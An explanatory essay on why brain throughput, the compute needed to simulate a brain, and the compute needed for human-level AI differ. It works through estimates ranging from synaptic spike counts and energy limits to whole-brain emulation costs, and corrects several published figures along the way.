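# Simulating a brain, matching its throughput, and building human-level AI: why the compute needed differs

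## Three quantities that are easily confused

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have compared the human brain with digital computers to forecast when artificial intelligence might match human intelligence. They usually estimate the brain's computing power in operations per second, then predict when an affordable machine will reach that number. The best-known forecasts of this kind came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

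*Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second, a spread of sixteen orders of magnitude. Some of that spread comes from ignorance about the brain, but much of it arises because people use one name for three different quantities: the processing a brain does, the computing power needed to simulate a brain, and the computing power needed to do what a brain can do, by any method that works.

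### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain processes information mainly through neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron collects input through its dendrites, which branch off the cell body, and sends output down a long fibre, the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions where the neuron meets other cells. At a typical synapse, the spike releases chemicals that cross a tiny gap and slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The size of this effect varies between synapses and changes with experience, and many neuroscientists think much of learning consists of such changes. Other cells and slower chemical messengers carry signals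 too, but most estimates of the brain's processing start from the arrival of a spike at a synapse, including Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that many later estimates rely on.

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the standard count of about 86 billion neurons to just four male brains, which support only a claim that the average lies between 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory counted 61 to 73 billion neurons in the brains of five elderly women. Roberto Lent, who led that laboratory, still defends the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), stressing how hard it is to obtain and study human brains after death.

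This disagreement hardly matters for comparisons with computers, because it concerns less than a factor of two. The number of synapses is a bigger problem. The usual figure is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, or very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Researchers typically get it by multiplying a neuron count by an average number of synapses per neuron, and both inputs are uncertain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* also halves the product to avoid counting each synapse twice, once from each side.

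### FLOP/s, and what it leaves out

Computers store a floating-point number as some digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a computer's arithmetic speed is usually measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith puts the V100, a data-centre chip from 2017 that cost around $10,000, at up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He puts Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a budget of about $1 billion, at 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

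Brains do no floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain requires a conversion. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes two methods. One counts a single FLOP each time a neuron, or a connection between neurons, could fire. The other counts the arithmetic in a computer model of the cells. The results differ, and no fact about the brain makes one of them correct. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, from published estimates ranging from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It describes this figure as a rough yardstick, since reaching that speed would not by itself make a machine reproduce a mind.

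FLOP/s is an incomplete measure even for comparing two computers, because a processor sits idle when the data it needs is not in memory or cannot reach it in time. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed about 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power.

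Speed also depends on numerical precision. The V100 reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s only on 16-bit numbers; on the 64-bit numbers used in traditional scientific computing, it reaches less than 10¹³. Fugaku's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, so the two speeds above are not directly comparable. On those figures, Fugaku costs about 25 times as much per FLOP/s as the V100, partly because its budget also paid for development, memory and a fast network. A FLOP/s estimate can show that a big enough machine exists, but not whether anyone could afford to use it.

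Running compute, naturally stated in FLOP/s, is what a finished system uses while it works. Training compute is the total FLOP used to create the system. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a figure of about 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of OpenAI's GPT-4. Comparisons with the brain are nearly always about running compute. But training is how developers turn computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, and a computer fast enough to run a human-level system is of little use without that software.

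### The definitions

*Brain throughput* is how much processing the brain does per second, in a stated unit such as spikes arriving at synapses. It is a biological quantity and does not depend on computer technology.

*Simulation compute* is the FLOP/s needed to run, in real time, a model that reproduces a brain's internal activity at a stated level of detail. The definition includes the level of detail because a model of molecules needs vastly more compute than a model of spikes.

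Simulation cost here means the cost of running what Zanichelli and colleagues call an "emulation", a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the same internal causes. They use "simulation" for a model that matches those outputs by any means. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the author's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

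*The compute needed for human-level AI* is the FLOP/s required to run a system that does what a human brain can do, by any method, at human speed. Carlsmith defines "what a brain can do" as a set of tasks, each with inputs and required outputs, without reference to neurons. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. The compute needed also depends on the software. The *minimum* is the compute needed with the best possible software, and the *achieved* amount is the compute needed with the software that exists at a given date.

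Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what we can learn from the brain about the minimum compute needed for human-level AI. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one existing bridge. Counting its bricks shows that, say, 100,000 are enough, but not how few would work.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he warned that this was not a measure of what the brain is "equivalent" to. *GATE* cites him for the claim that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which sounds like throughput. It then raises the figure by one to two orders of magnitude, because the brain is highly efficient, and uses the result as the running compute for the hardest human tasks. The increase would make sense for a throughput figure. It is harder to justify for an estimate of what a computer needs,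 though one could defend it as an allowance for imperfect software. *GATE* attaches two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction, so confusing the two quantities probably makes little difference there.

*Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) is an older and worse case. It estimated that renting enough hardware for a brain would cost between $3 and $1 trillion an hour at 2015 prices. The low figure uses an estimate by Moravec, who scaled up from the computation needed to do the retina's job. The high figure is for a simulation that includes the brain's metabolism. The range therefore runs from the cost of doing a brain's work to the cost of copying a brain, and should not be read as uncertainty about a single price.

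AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines human-level hardware as a machine that performs as many computations per second as a brain at no greater cost. It points out that human-level AI could arrive before such hardware does, if the software is good enough to compensate.

### A worked example: the 6502

The three quantities are easier to see in a machine that engineers fully understand, such as the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from 1975. It powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. It has about 3,500 transistors, the switches that make up a chip. This example assumes a 6502 running at 1 MHz, or a million clock cycles per second.

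The processor's throughput is well under a million instructions per second. Every instruction takes at least two clock cycles and many take more, so a typical program executes roughly 300,000 instructions per second.

In a simulation of the chip itself, each transistor can switch on either half of the clock cycle. Updating 3,510 transistors two million times a second means about 7 billion updates a second, more than 20,000 times the instruction rate. This figure is only nominal. Real simulators re-evaluate the circuit several times after each change until it settles, as NESdev Wiki's *6502* explains, while a well-designed one can skip the parts where nothing has changed. Measured speeds suggest 7 billion is, if anything, low. The open-source simulator *perfect6502* reached one thirtieth of the original chip's speed on a high-end processor of 2020. Such a processor runs at roughly 4 billion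 cycles per second, so simulating the chip in real time would take about 120 billion cycles per second.

Even at this one level of detail, the compute needed depends on the program and the hardware. An early simulator written in C ran a thousand times slower than the real chip. A later one, *perfect6502*, was 150 times slower on a 2014 processor. By 2020 it was only thirty times slower, an improvement that looks too large to come from faster processors alone. Wojtowicz (2015), in *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*, made a simulator of the same chip three to four times faster purely by changing the program. Hobbyists ran a version in real time on a reconfigurable chip with a clock of only about 50 MHz, because that hardware can update many parts of the circuit at once.

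The remaining option is to write a native program for a modern computer that does the same job as the 6502, such as playing *Space Invaders*. The compute this needs depends on the programmer. The 6502 handles eight bits at a time and has no instruction for multiplication, so multiplying two numbers takes it dozens of steps where a modern processor needs one. An efficient native program could therefore use fewer instructions per second than the 6502 did, while a careless one, running in a web browser on top of several layers of other software, could easily use many more. Either would probably need far less compute than the transistor simulation.

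Unlike simulation, writing the native program requires knowing what the job is. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a transistor-level simulation of a processor that could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. For instance, they disabled transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any of 1,565 others made no difference, and a few transistors seemed to matter for only one game. Those few do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game happened to need, rather than anything specific to that game. The tools found structure in the data but did not recover how the processor works. A researcher in that position can copy the chip using a lot of compute, but cannot write the native program that would need less.

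Carlsmith applies the same count to the V100. One operation per transistor per clock tick gives 2×10¹⁹ operations per second, but the chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the count is too high by a factor of about 200,000. Neither chip's ratio can be applied to the brain, because nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor, many of which are needed for each useful step, or more like an instruction.

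Forecasters care most about the compute needed for human-level AI, because a system that can do human work would have the same economic and social effects whether or not it resembled a brain internally. This amount need not fall between the brain's throughput and the compute needed to simulate a brain.

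## How much processing the brain itself does

The brain's throughput depends on what one counts. If its 86 billion neurons fire once a second on average, the brain produces about 10¹¹ spikes a second. Each spike reaches thousands of synapses, so the same activity amounts to more than 10¹⁴ arrivals at synapses per second. Most published estimates count arrivals, but nobody has shown that this is the right unit. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) notes that the relevant scale could be the whole cell, the synapse, or the receptor molecules that detect chemical signals at a synapse.

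### Counting spikes at synapses

The basic calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes each one receives per second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses these inputs:

1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ arrivals per second

Most of the range comes from the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 20. The synapse count varies by less than a factor of two, which is probably too narrow, given that the usual figure goes up to 10¹⁵. The calculation also assumes that fast-firing neurons have about as many synapses as slow ones. If they have more, the true total is higher.

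Energy limits how fast neurons can fire on average. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, reports that more than 3.1 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the brain normally consumes. That limit depends on an estimate of how much energy each spike uses. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, take 8 spikes per second as a reasonable average for a rat's cortex, where each spike uses less energy.

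Older estimates run from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ events a second, largely because they use different inputs in the same multiplication. Ten billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing once every ten seconds, give 10¹². A hundred billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, firing 100 times a second, give 10¹⁷. Carver Mead, the engineer who pioneered neuromorphic chips, published a figure of about 10¹⁶ in 1990, equivalent to 10¹⁵ synapses at ten spikes a second. The top of the range now looks untenable, since 100 spikes a second is about 30 times the rate the brain can sustain according to Sandberg's figure.

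In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle instead estimated the brain's processing from its energy use. According to Sandberg, Merkle assumed that the brain has 10 W of usable power and that a spike needs 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules (J) to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next. That allows 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. Merkle took the number of synaptic operations to be about the same, and his final range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second.

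The physicist Karlheinz Meier combined the two approaches. He multiplied 10¹¹ spikes a second by 10⁻¹⁰ J each, which gives 10 W, and 10¹⁵ spike arrivals at synapses a second by 10⁻¹⁴ J each, which gives another 10 W. The total matches the brain's actual consumption of about 20 W. But in an energy audit that Sandberg also cites, spikes use only about 13% of the brain's energy, and the release and recycling of chemical transmitters, together with calcium movements, use about 1%. Most of the rest goes on upkeep, such as maintaining resting voltages. If that audit is right, Meier's counts or his energies per event are several times too high.

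Some estimates of the brain's processing count more than spikes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* counts only arriving spikes at the low end of its range. Adding the processing in dendrites before a neuron fires, and then slower chemical signals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, raises the figure by orders of magnitude. The philosopher Paul Thagard went further and suggested that individual protein molecules might count as computing elements. A researcher who disagrees with Thagard may accept his biology but prefer to count a different unit.

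### From spikes to FLOP/s

AI Impacts chose to count arrivals at synapses partly because computer engineers already measure something similar. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer passes information across a network. The benchmark uses a large random graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The computer starts at one node, visits all its neighbours, then visits their neighbours, and so on until it has followed every edge. If neurons are nodes and synapses are edges, each spike arriving at a synapse is one traversal, and the brain runs at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The American supercomputer Sequoia, the fastest on the November 2014 ranking, reached about 24 trillion.

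The comparison is loose. Nodes in the benchmark's graphs have about 32 edges each, while neurons have 3,600 to 6,400 synapses, counting incoming and outgoing ones. AI Impacts argues that this matters little, because the time such a search takes depends mostly on the total number of edges. It also expects a random graph to be harder for a computer than the brain's wiring, if more of the brain's connections are local. A spike might carry more information than the traversal of an edge, because its exact timing can matter. One of the page's authors expects this to matter by less than a factor of two, since doubling the number of moments at which a spike could arrive adds only one bit of information.

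AI Impacts then converted TEPS into FLOP/s. It found a median of 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s across eight supercomputers, and a mean of 1.7 billion. Dividing the brain's TEPS by the median gives 0.9–33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Using the mean would raise both ends by about 12%, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

The bigger problem is that the conversion assumes brains and supercomputers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic. At the median ratio, a supercomputer can do about 500 FLOP in the time it takes to traverse one edge. The conversion therefore assumes about 500 FLOP for every spike that arrives at a synapse, a figure based entirely on supercomputers. AI Impacts acknowledges that it has not investigated whether the brain's ratio is similar.

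The ratio between FLOP/s and TEPS varies even on a single chip. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Nvidia's B200 performs about ten times as many operations per joule on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Searching a graph involves no floating-point arithmetic, so switching to a smaller number format raises the chip's FLOP/s without changing its TEPS. The eight supercomputers had similar ratios because their builders designed them for similar work, mostly scientific calculations with 64-bit numbers.

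Computers also separate memory from processing, so they use a lot of energy moving data between the two. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J) to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. Programmers reduce the number of fetches by reusing each number many times once it has arrived. A synapse doesn't need to fetch the strength of its connection, because that strength is a physical property of the synapse itself. There is little reason to expect two such different designs to have the same balance between processing and moving data.

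The conversion gives the size of a supercomputer, of the kind built around 2014, that could pass messages as fast as the brain does, but most of that machine's arithmetic might have no counterpart in the brain.

### The ceiling set by energy

Physics limits how much irreversible processing any system can do with a given amount of energy. The limit comes from Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) illustrates it with an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and nothing in the output reveals which. The gate has lost information, and losing information has a minimum energy cost. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about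 310 kelvin, that is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit

A brain running on 20 W can therefore erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits a second.

Sandberg gives 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit and a ceiling of 1.6 × 10²² operations a second, more than twice as high as his formula, *kT* ln 2, gives. The formula is correct, but he probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm, since his energy figure matches *kT* × 0.301. Levy and colleagues get 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J at the same temperature. The error also inflates Sandberg's figure of 20 million operations a second for each synapse, which should be about 8 million. It doesn't affect his argument, which concerns orders of magnitude.

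The ceiling applies only to operations that erase information. A computer could in principle avoid it by using reversible operations, whose inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs. Neurons do not appear to work that way. Levy and colleagues point out that a neuron stores incoming charge on its membrane until it fires, then returns to its resting voltage, which clears that charge and dissipates energy.

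The ceiling is also a count of erased bits, and a single FLOP in an ordinary processor erases many. Its value depends on how much of the brain's energy one includes. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the 3.7 W that it attributes to spiking in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and gets 1.2 × 10²¹ elementary operations a second. This too is a maximum, which the cortex would reach only if it worked at the physical limit.

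Estimates of how close the brain comes to the minimum possible energy use differ enormously. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes that the brain's computing and communication take only 1.26 times the minimum. It assumes that the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ double-precision operations a second, each erasing 128 bits. That would need at least 2.37 W, and the paper allots about 3 W to computing and communication. But the operation rate comes from the paper's own computing model, so the near-perfect efficiency mostly follows from that assumption. Sandberg had already warned that anyone who assumes a number of operations and then calculates the energy those operations need can get any answer they want.

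One estimate he reports, at the other extreme, uses a simple mathematical model of spiking neurons in which the network loses about one bit of information per spike. At one spike per neuron per second, the whole brain would lose 10¹¹ bits a second, for which the Landauer minimum is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W. By this estimate, the brain uses tens of billions of times the minimum power.

Levy and colleagues show that the amount of energy a neuron is said to use for computation depends heavily on the definition of computation, though its total energy use stays the same. They first count everything a neuron does between spikes as computation. Resetting the membrane takes about 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ J per spike, and they assume that a spike carries 6 bits, so each bit takes more than ten million times the physical minimum energy. Including inhibitory signals and leaking charge raises this to over a billion times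 the minimum. They then reclassify nearly all of this energy use as communication within the cell, which carries signals from the synapses to the start of the axon, where spikes begin. Under this definition, computation is only the adding up of the channels that respond there, and they predict that its last step, just before the neuron fires, uses close to the minimum energy.

### What the cortex spends on computation

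Levy and Victoria Calvert later applied the same distinction to the human cortex. Their model treats each neuron as estimating some quantity from its inputs and transmitting the estimate through the timing of its spikes. They then divided up the cortex's use of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. *Brain power*, a commentary by Vijay Balasubramanian, explains what each category includes. Computation covers the energy used to pump back the ions that flow in at excitatory synapses between spikes. Communication covers the energy used to produce spikes, maintain the resting voltage of axons, and recycle the packets that hold chemical transmitters. The growth of synapses uses another 27% of the cortex's power.

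*Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, April 2020) estimated that computation uses 0.2 W and long-distance communication over 20 times that. Their revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use, but these combine to predict synapse number*, estimated 0.1 W for computation and 3.5 W for communication, a ratio of 35. The paper they published in 2021 gives the same ratio. The exact ratio depends on how the energy use is tallied, but in both versions communication uses far more energy than computation, and a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the physical minimum energy per bit.

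In the revised version of their paper, Levy and Calvert also predicted in two ways how many synaptic transmissions it takes to make a neuron fire, and got 2,500 and 2,000. These results agree fairly well, which supports the idea that evolution traded off the energy used for computation against the energy used for communication. But a different way of dividing energy use between the two might fit equally well.

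The audit suggests that the brain uses most of its energy to move signals around, which lends some support to measuring the brain in TEPS. But nobody can tell from it how many operations the brain performs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites the audit in support of a central figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, saying that such estimates adjust for the roughly 95% of neural energy that goes on communication. Converting a share of energy into a share of operations would require knowing how much energy each operation uses, and nobody can work that out without first deciding what an operation is.

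### Ten bits a second

The lowest well-known figure for the brain comes from measuring behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) conclude that people take in information, think and act at about 10 bits a second. They work out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits each key. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so typing runs at about 10 bits a second.

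Finger speed does not seem to limit how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record-holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which comes to about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits a second. Across the tasks that Zheng and Meister list, the rate runs from about 5 to 50 bits a second.

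The senses take in far more than the roughly 10 bits a second that a person acts on. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone, one of the eye's colour-detecting cells, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each firing up to 50 times a second under strong stimulation. Each spike carries about 2 bits, so the nerve can carry at most 100 million bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives an estimate for the nerve that is ten times lower. Even one neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person acts on.

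The exact behavioural rate depends on which differences in behaviour are counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits a second for speech at the level of sounds, but about 13 at the level of words. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) stresses that all existing measurements come from people using natural bodies in tasks with fixed rules. Neither point is evidence that behaviour runs at millions of bits a second.

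The best objection concerns unconscious processing. Zheng and Meister answer one version of it with experiments in which scientists raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly to the narrower range of angles, they would have learned only about two bits. This is a reasonable reply about learning, but it doesn't cover the control of movement. In a comment described in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of the body. They say controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person processes. A method that treats small variations in movement as noise will miss this information.

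Meister told the *New York Times* (Zimmer 2024) that the result was "a bit of a counterweight" to hyperbole about how complex and powerful the brain is. The result does show that behaviour is slow, but the information in an output is a poor guide to the processing behind it. A chess program might spend a minute examining millions of positions before choosing one of 30 legal moves. The choice carries about 5 bits, so the program's output rate is less than a tenth of a bit per second, which is no basis for estimating how fast a computer it needs.

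Throughput is a count of particular events, such as spikes arriving at synapses or choices between actions. Converting such a count to FLOP/s requires choosing how many FLOP to assign to each event. At one FLOP per arriving spike, AI Impacts' count becomes about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At the supercomputers' ratio, it is 500 times higher. Sandberg cites a detailed model of a neuron's electrical currents that needs 1.2 million FLOP per second of activity for each small section of the cell. Giving every synapse its own section would take at least 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, even though the number of spikes would be the same.

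## What it would cost to simulate a brain

Estimates of the compute needed to simulate a human brain range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of average activity in groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for a model of every molecule. Nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much of the brain's biology a model has to reproduce.

### What an emulation has to match

The distinction that Zanichelli and colleagues draw between emulation and simulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that also contains the best-known cost estimates. In their mathematical version, a system has a state *x*, and at each step a rule *f* combines that state with the inputs *I* to produce the next state:

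*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

A model simulates a system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the system if it also follows the same rule for moving from one state to the next, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so no model could track a particular brain's activity exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom would therefore accept a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise.

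Schons explains in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that large language models are simulations in this sense. The compute needed to run them is evidence about how much human-level AI would need, but it doesn't indicate how much simulating a brain would take.

Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum standard for calling a model a brain emulation, though a model could meet it and still be inaccurate. The standard requires a complete and verified wiring diagram, neurons divided into compartments, diverse cell types, interacting chemical signalling systems, connections that grow and disappear, and time steps of microseconds or less.

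### How each level of detail multiplies the cost

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme by John Fiala, a participant in their 2007 workshop. They estimate the cost of a level by multiplying the number of items to update, the FLOP per update and the number of updates per second. These are some of their figures for a human brain:

| Level | What the model tracks | Items | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Total FLOP/s |
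|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual spikes and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ (should be 10¹⁹) |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in small sections of each cell | 10¹⁵ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | The same, plus concentrations of about 100 chemicals | 10¹⁸ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
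| 9. Protein complexes | The same, plus proteins, their states and their locations | 10²¹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10²⁵ | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

The spiking-network total is printed as 10¹⁸, but 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ is 10¹⁹. AI Impacts (2015) repeated the error in its survey of brain estimates. The electrophysiology estimate also has a units problem. Sandberg and Bostrom label its 1,000 FLOP as per millisecond, which would make the total 10²¹. Their 10²² is right only if each 0.1-millisecond step takes 1,000 FLOP. They did warn that these were order-of-magnitude estimates, and under their hardware trends, computing power would grow tenfold in only about four to six years.

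Simulating electrophysiology instead of just spikes takes ten times as many steps per second, because ion channels, the pores that let charge through a cell's membrane, change quickly. Each step also takes about 100 times as much arithmetic. A spiking model only adds up inputs and checks whether the total has crossed a threshold, while the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how a spike forms, calculate the current through each type of channel. In Izhikevich's comparison, the simplest spiking neuron takes 5 FLOP per millisecond and a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes 1,200.

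Voltage varies along a dendrite, so modellers divide each neuron into compartments short enough for the voltage to be nearly uniform within each one. Where dendrites branch heavily, a compartment may be 10 micrometres long or less. Sandberg and Bostrom assume roughly one compartment per synapse, or 10,000 per neuron, so the total is still 10¹⁵, but it now counts compartments.

A simulation at the metabolome level has ten times as many compartments and tracks 100 chemicals in each, so it needs 1,000 times as much compute. For single molecules, most of the increase comes from shortening the time step to a millionth of a nanosecond.

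The multiplication assumes that a program updates everything at the same rate, which probably overstates the compute needed for slow processes. Genes switch on and off over minutes to hours, so a model of that process could use much longer time steps than a model of neurons firing, as Sandberg and Bostrom note.

### The 2025 scenarios

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing resources needed to run two reference models. Their lower bound uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron has a single voltage that rises with input, leaks away over time, and resets when it reaches a threshold. An incoming spike produces a response that rises and fades smoothly.

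Their "moderately complex" model uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each. They base this number on Carlsmith, whom they cite for the view that two to five are often enough. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which rapid use depletes a synapse's limited resources and rest restores them.

To estimate the cost, they followed a method by Skocik and Long. It involves counting the arithmetic operations needed to update one neuron or synapse, then multiplying by the number of steps per second and by the number of neurons or synapses in the brain. For the moderately complex model, with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, their data give:

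86 billion neurons × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. Each synapse needs only 8 FLOP per step, but the simulation updates it 10,000 times a second whether or not a spike has arrived.

This total is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's corrected figure for a spiking network, even though the neurons are much more detailed. The extra detail adds little compute because there are only five compartments for about 2,000 synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology level has thousands of times as many compartments, so it needs about 700 times as much compute in total.

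Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that simulating a human brain would need a large cluster, but that systems like xAI's Colossus could do it. At the time, Colossus had 100,000 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, with a combined theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At that peak speed, the simulation would use about a seventh of the machine.

That is too optimistic, because the peak relies on circuits designed to multiply large, dense tables of numbers. Connections in the brain are sparse and irregular, so a simulation can make little use of those circuits. Without them, an H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, and the simulation needs around 209,000 chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, all 100,000 chips would still fall slightly short. Both estimates assume that the chips never wait for data.

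### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of these updates are unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, each of its synapses receives one spike in every 10,000 steps. Between spikes the synapse's state decays along a known curve, so a program can wait until the next spike to calculate it. Programmers call this event-driven simulation, and neuromorphic chips typically work this way.

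An analysis posted online in 2026 estimated how much this would save, starting from the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ figure. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped produce the detailed estimates in the appendices. Most of the arithmetic is correct, but some steps are too optimistic.

An event-driven update takes about 100 FLOP, mostly to calculate three exponential decays. At one spike per second, this reduces the compute needed to simulate a synapse from 80,000 FLOP/s to 100 FLOP/s, a factor of 800. At three spikes per second, the factor is about 270.

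The reduction for the whole brain is much smaller, because the voltages inside the neurons change continuously and still need updating at every step. Neurons still need 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and synapses now add only 1.7 × 10¹⁶. The total is about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, 44 times less than the original. Even if synapses needed no compute, the reduction could not exceed 47-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues write that event-driven synapses would cut the compute for this model by several orders of magnitude, but that is impossible given their own figures for neurons.

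Schons gives 1 to 10 million operations per second for a neuron and its synapses. The event-driven total is 3.7 million per neuron, which is within that range. Updating every synapse at every step would take 160 million per neuron.

Sandberg and Bostrom had concluded that event-driven simulation would bring almost no saving. Their formulas assume a conventional program that updates neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrive. With 10,000 steps a second, and 10,000 synapses per neuron each receiving one spike a second, the program does about as many neuron updates as synapse updates, so there is little waste to remove. The saving in the 2026 analysis is large because the program it starts with is more wasteful.

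The analysis then allows for learning, which roughly doubles the work at each synapse, and for the inefficiency of sending spikes between thousands of chips. It arrives at about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The lower figure is suspicious because neurons alone use that much. It comes from halving the operation count to allow for 16-bit arithmetic, but shorter numbers make each operation faster and don't reduce the number of operations. Without the halving, the range is about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The analysis also divides the halved count by the chip's 16-bit speed, so it counts the same benefit twice. Correcting this raises its central estimate of the chips needed for arithmetic from about 5,000 to 9,000.

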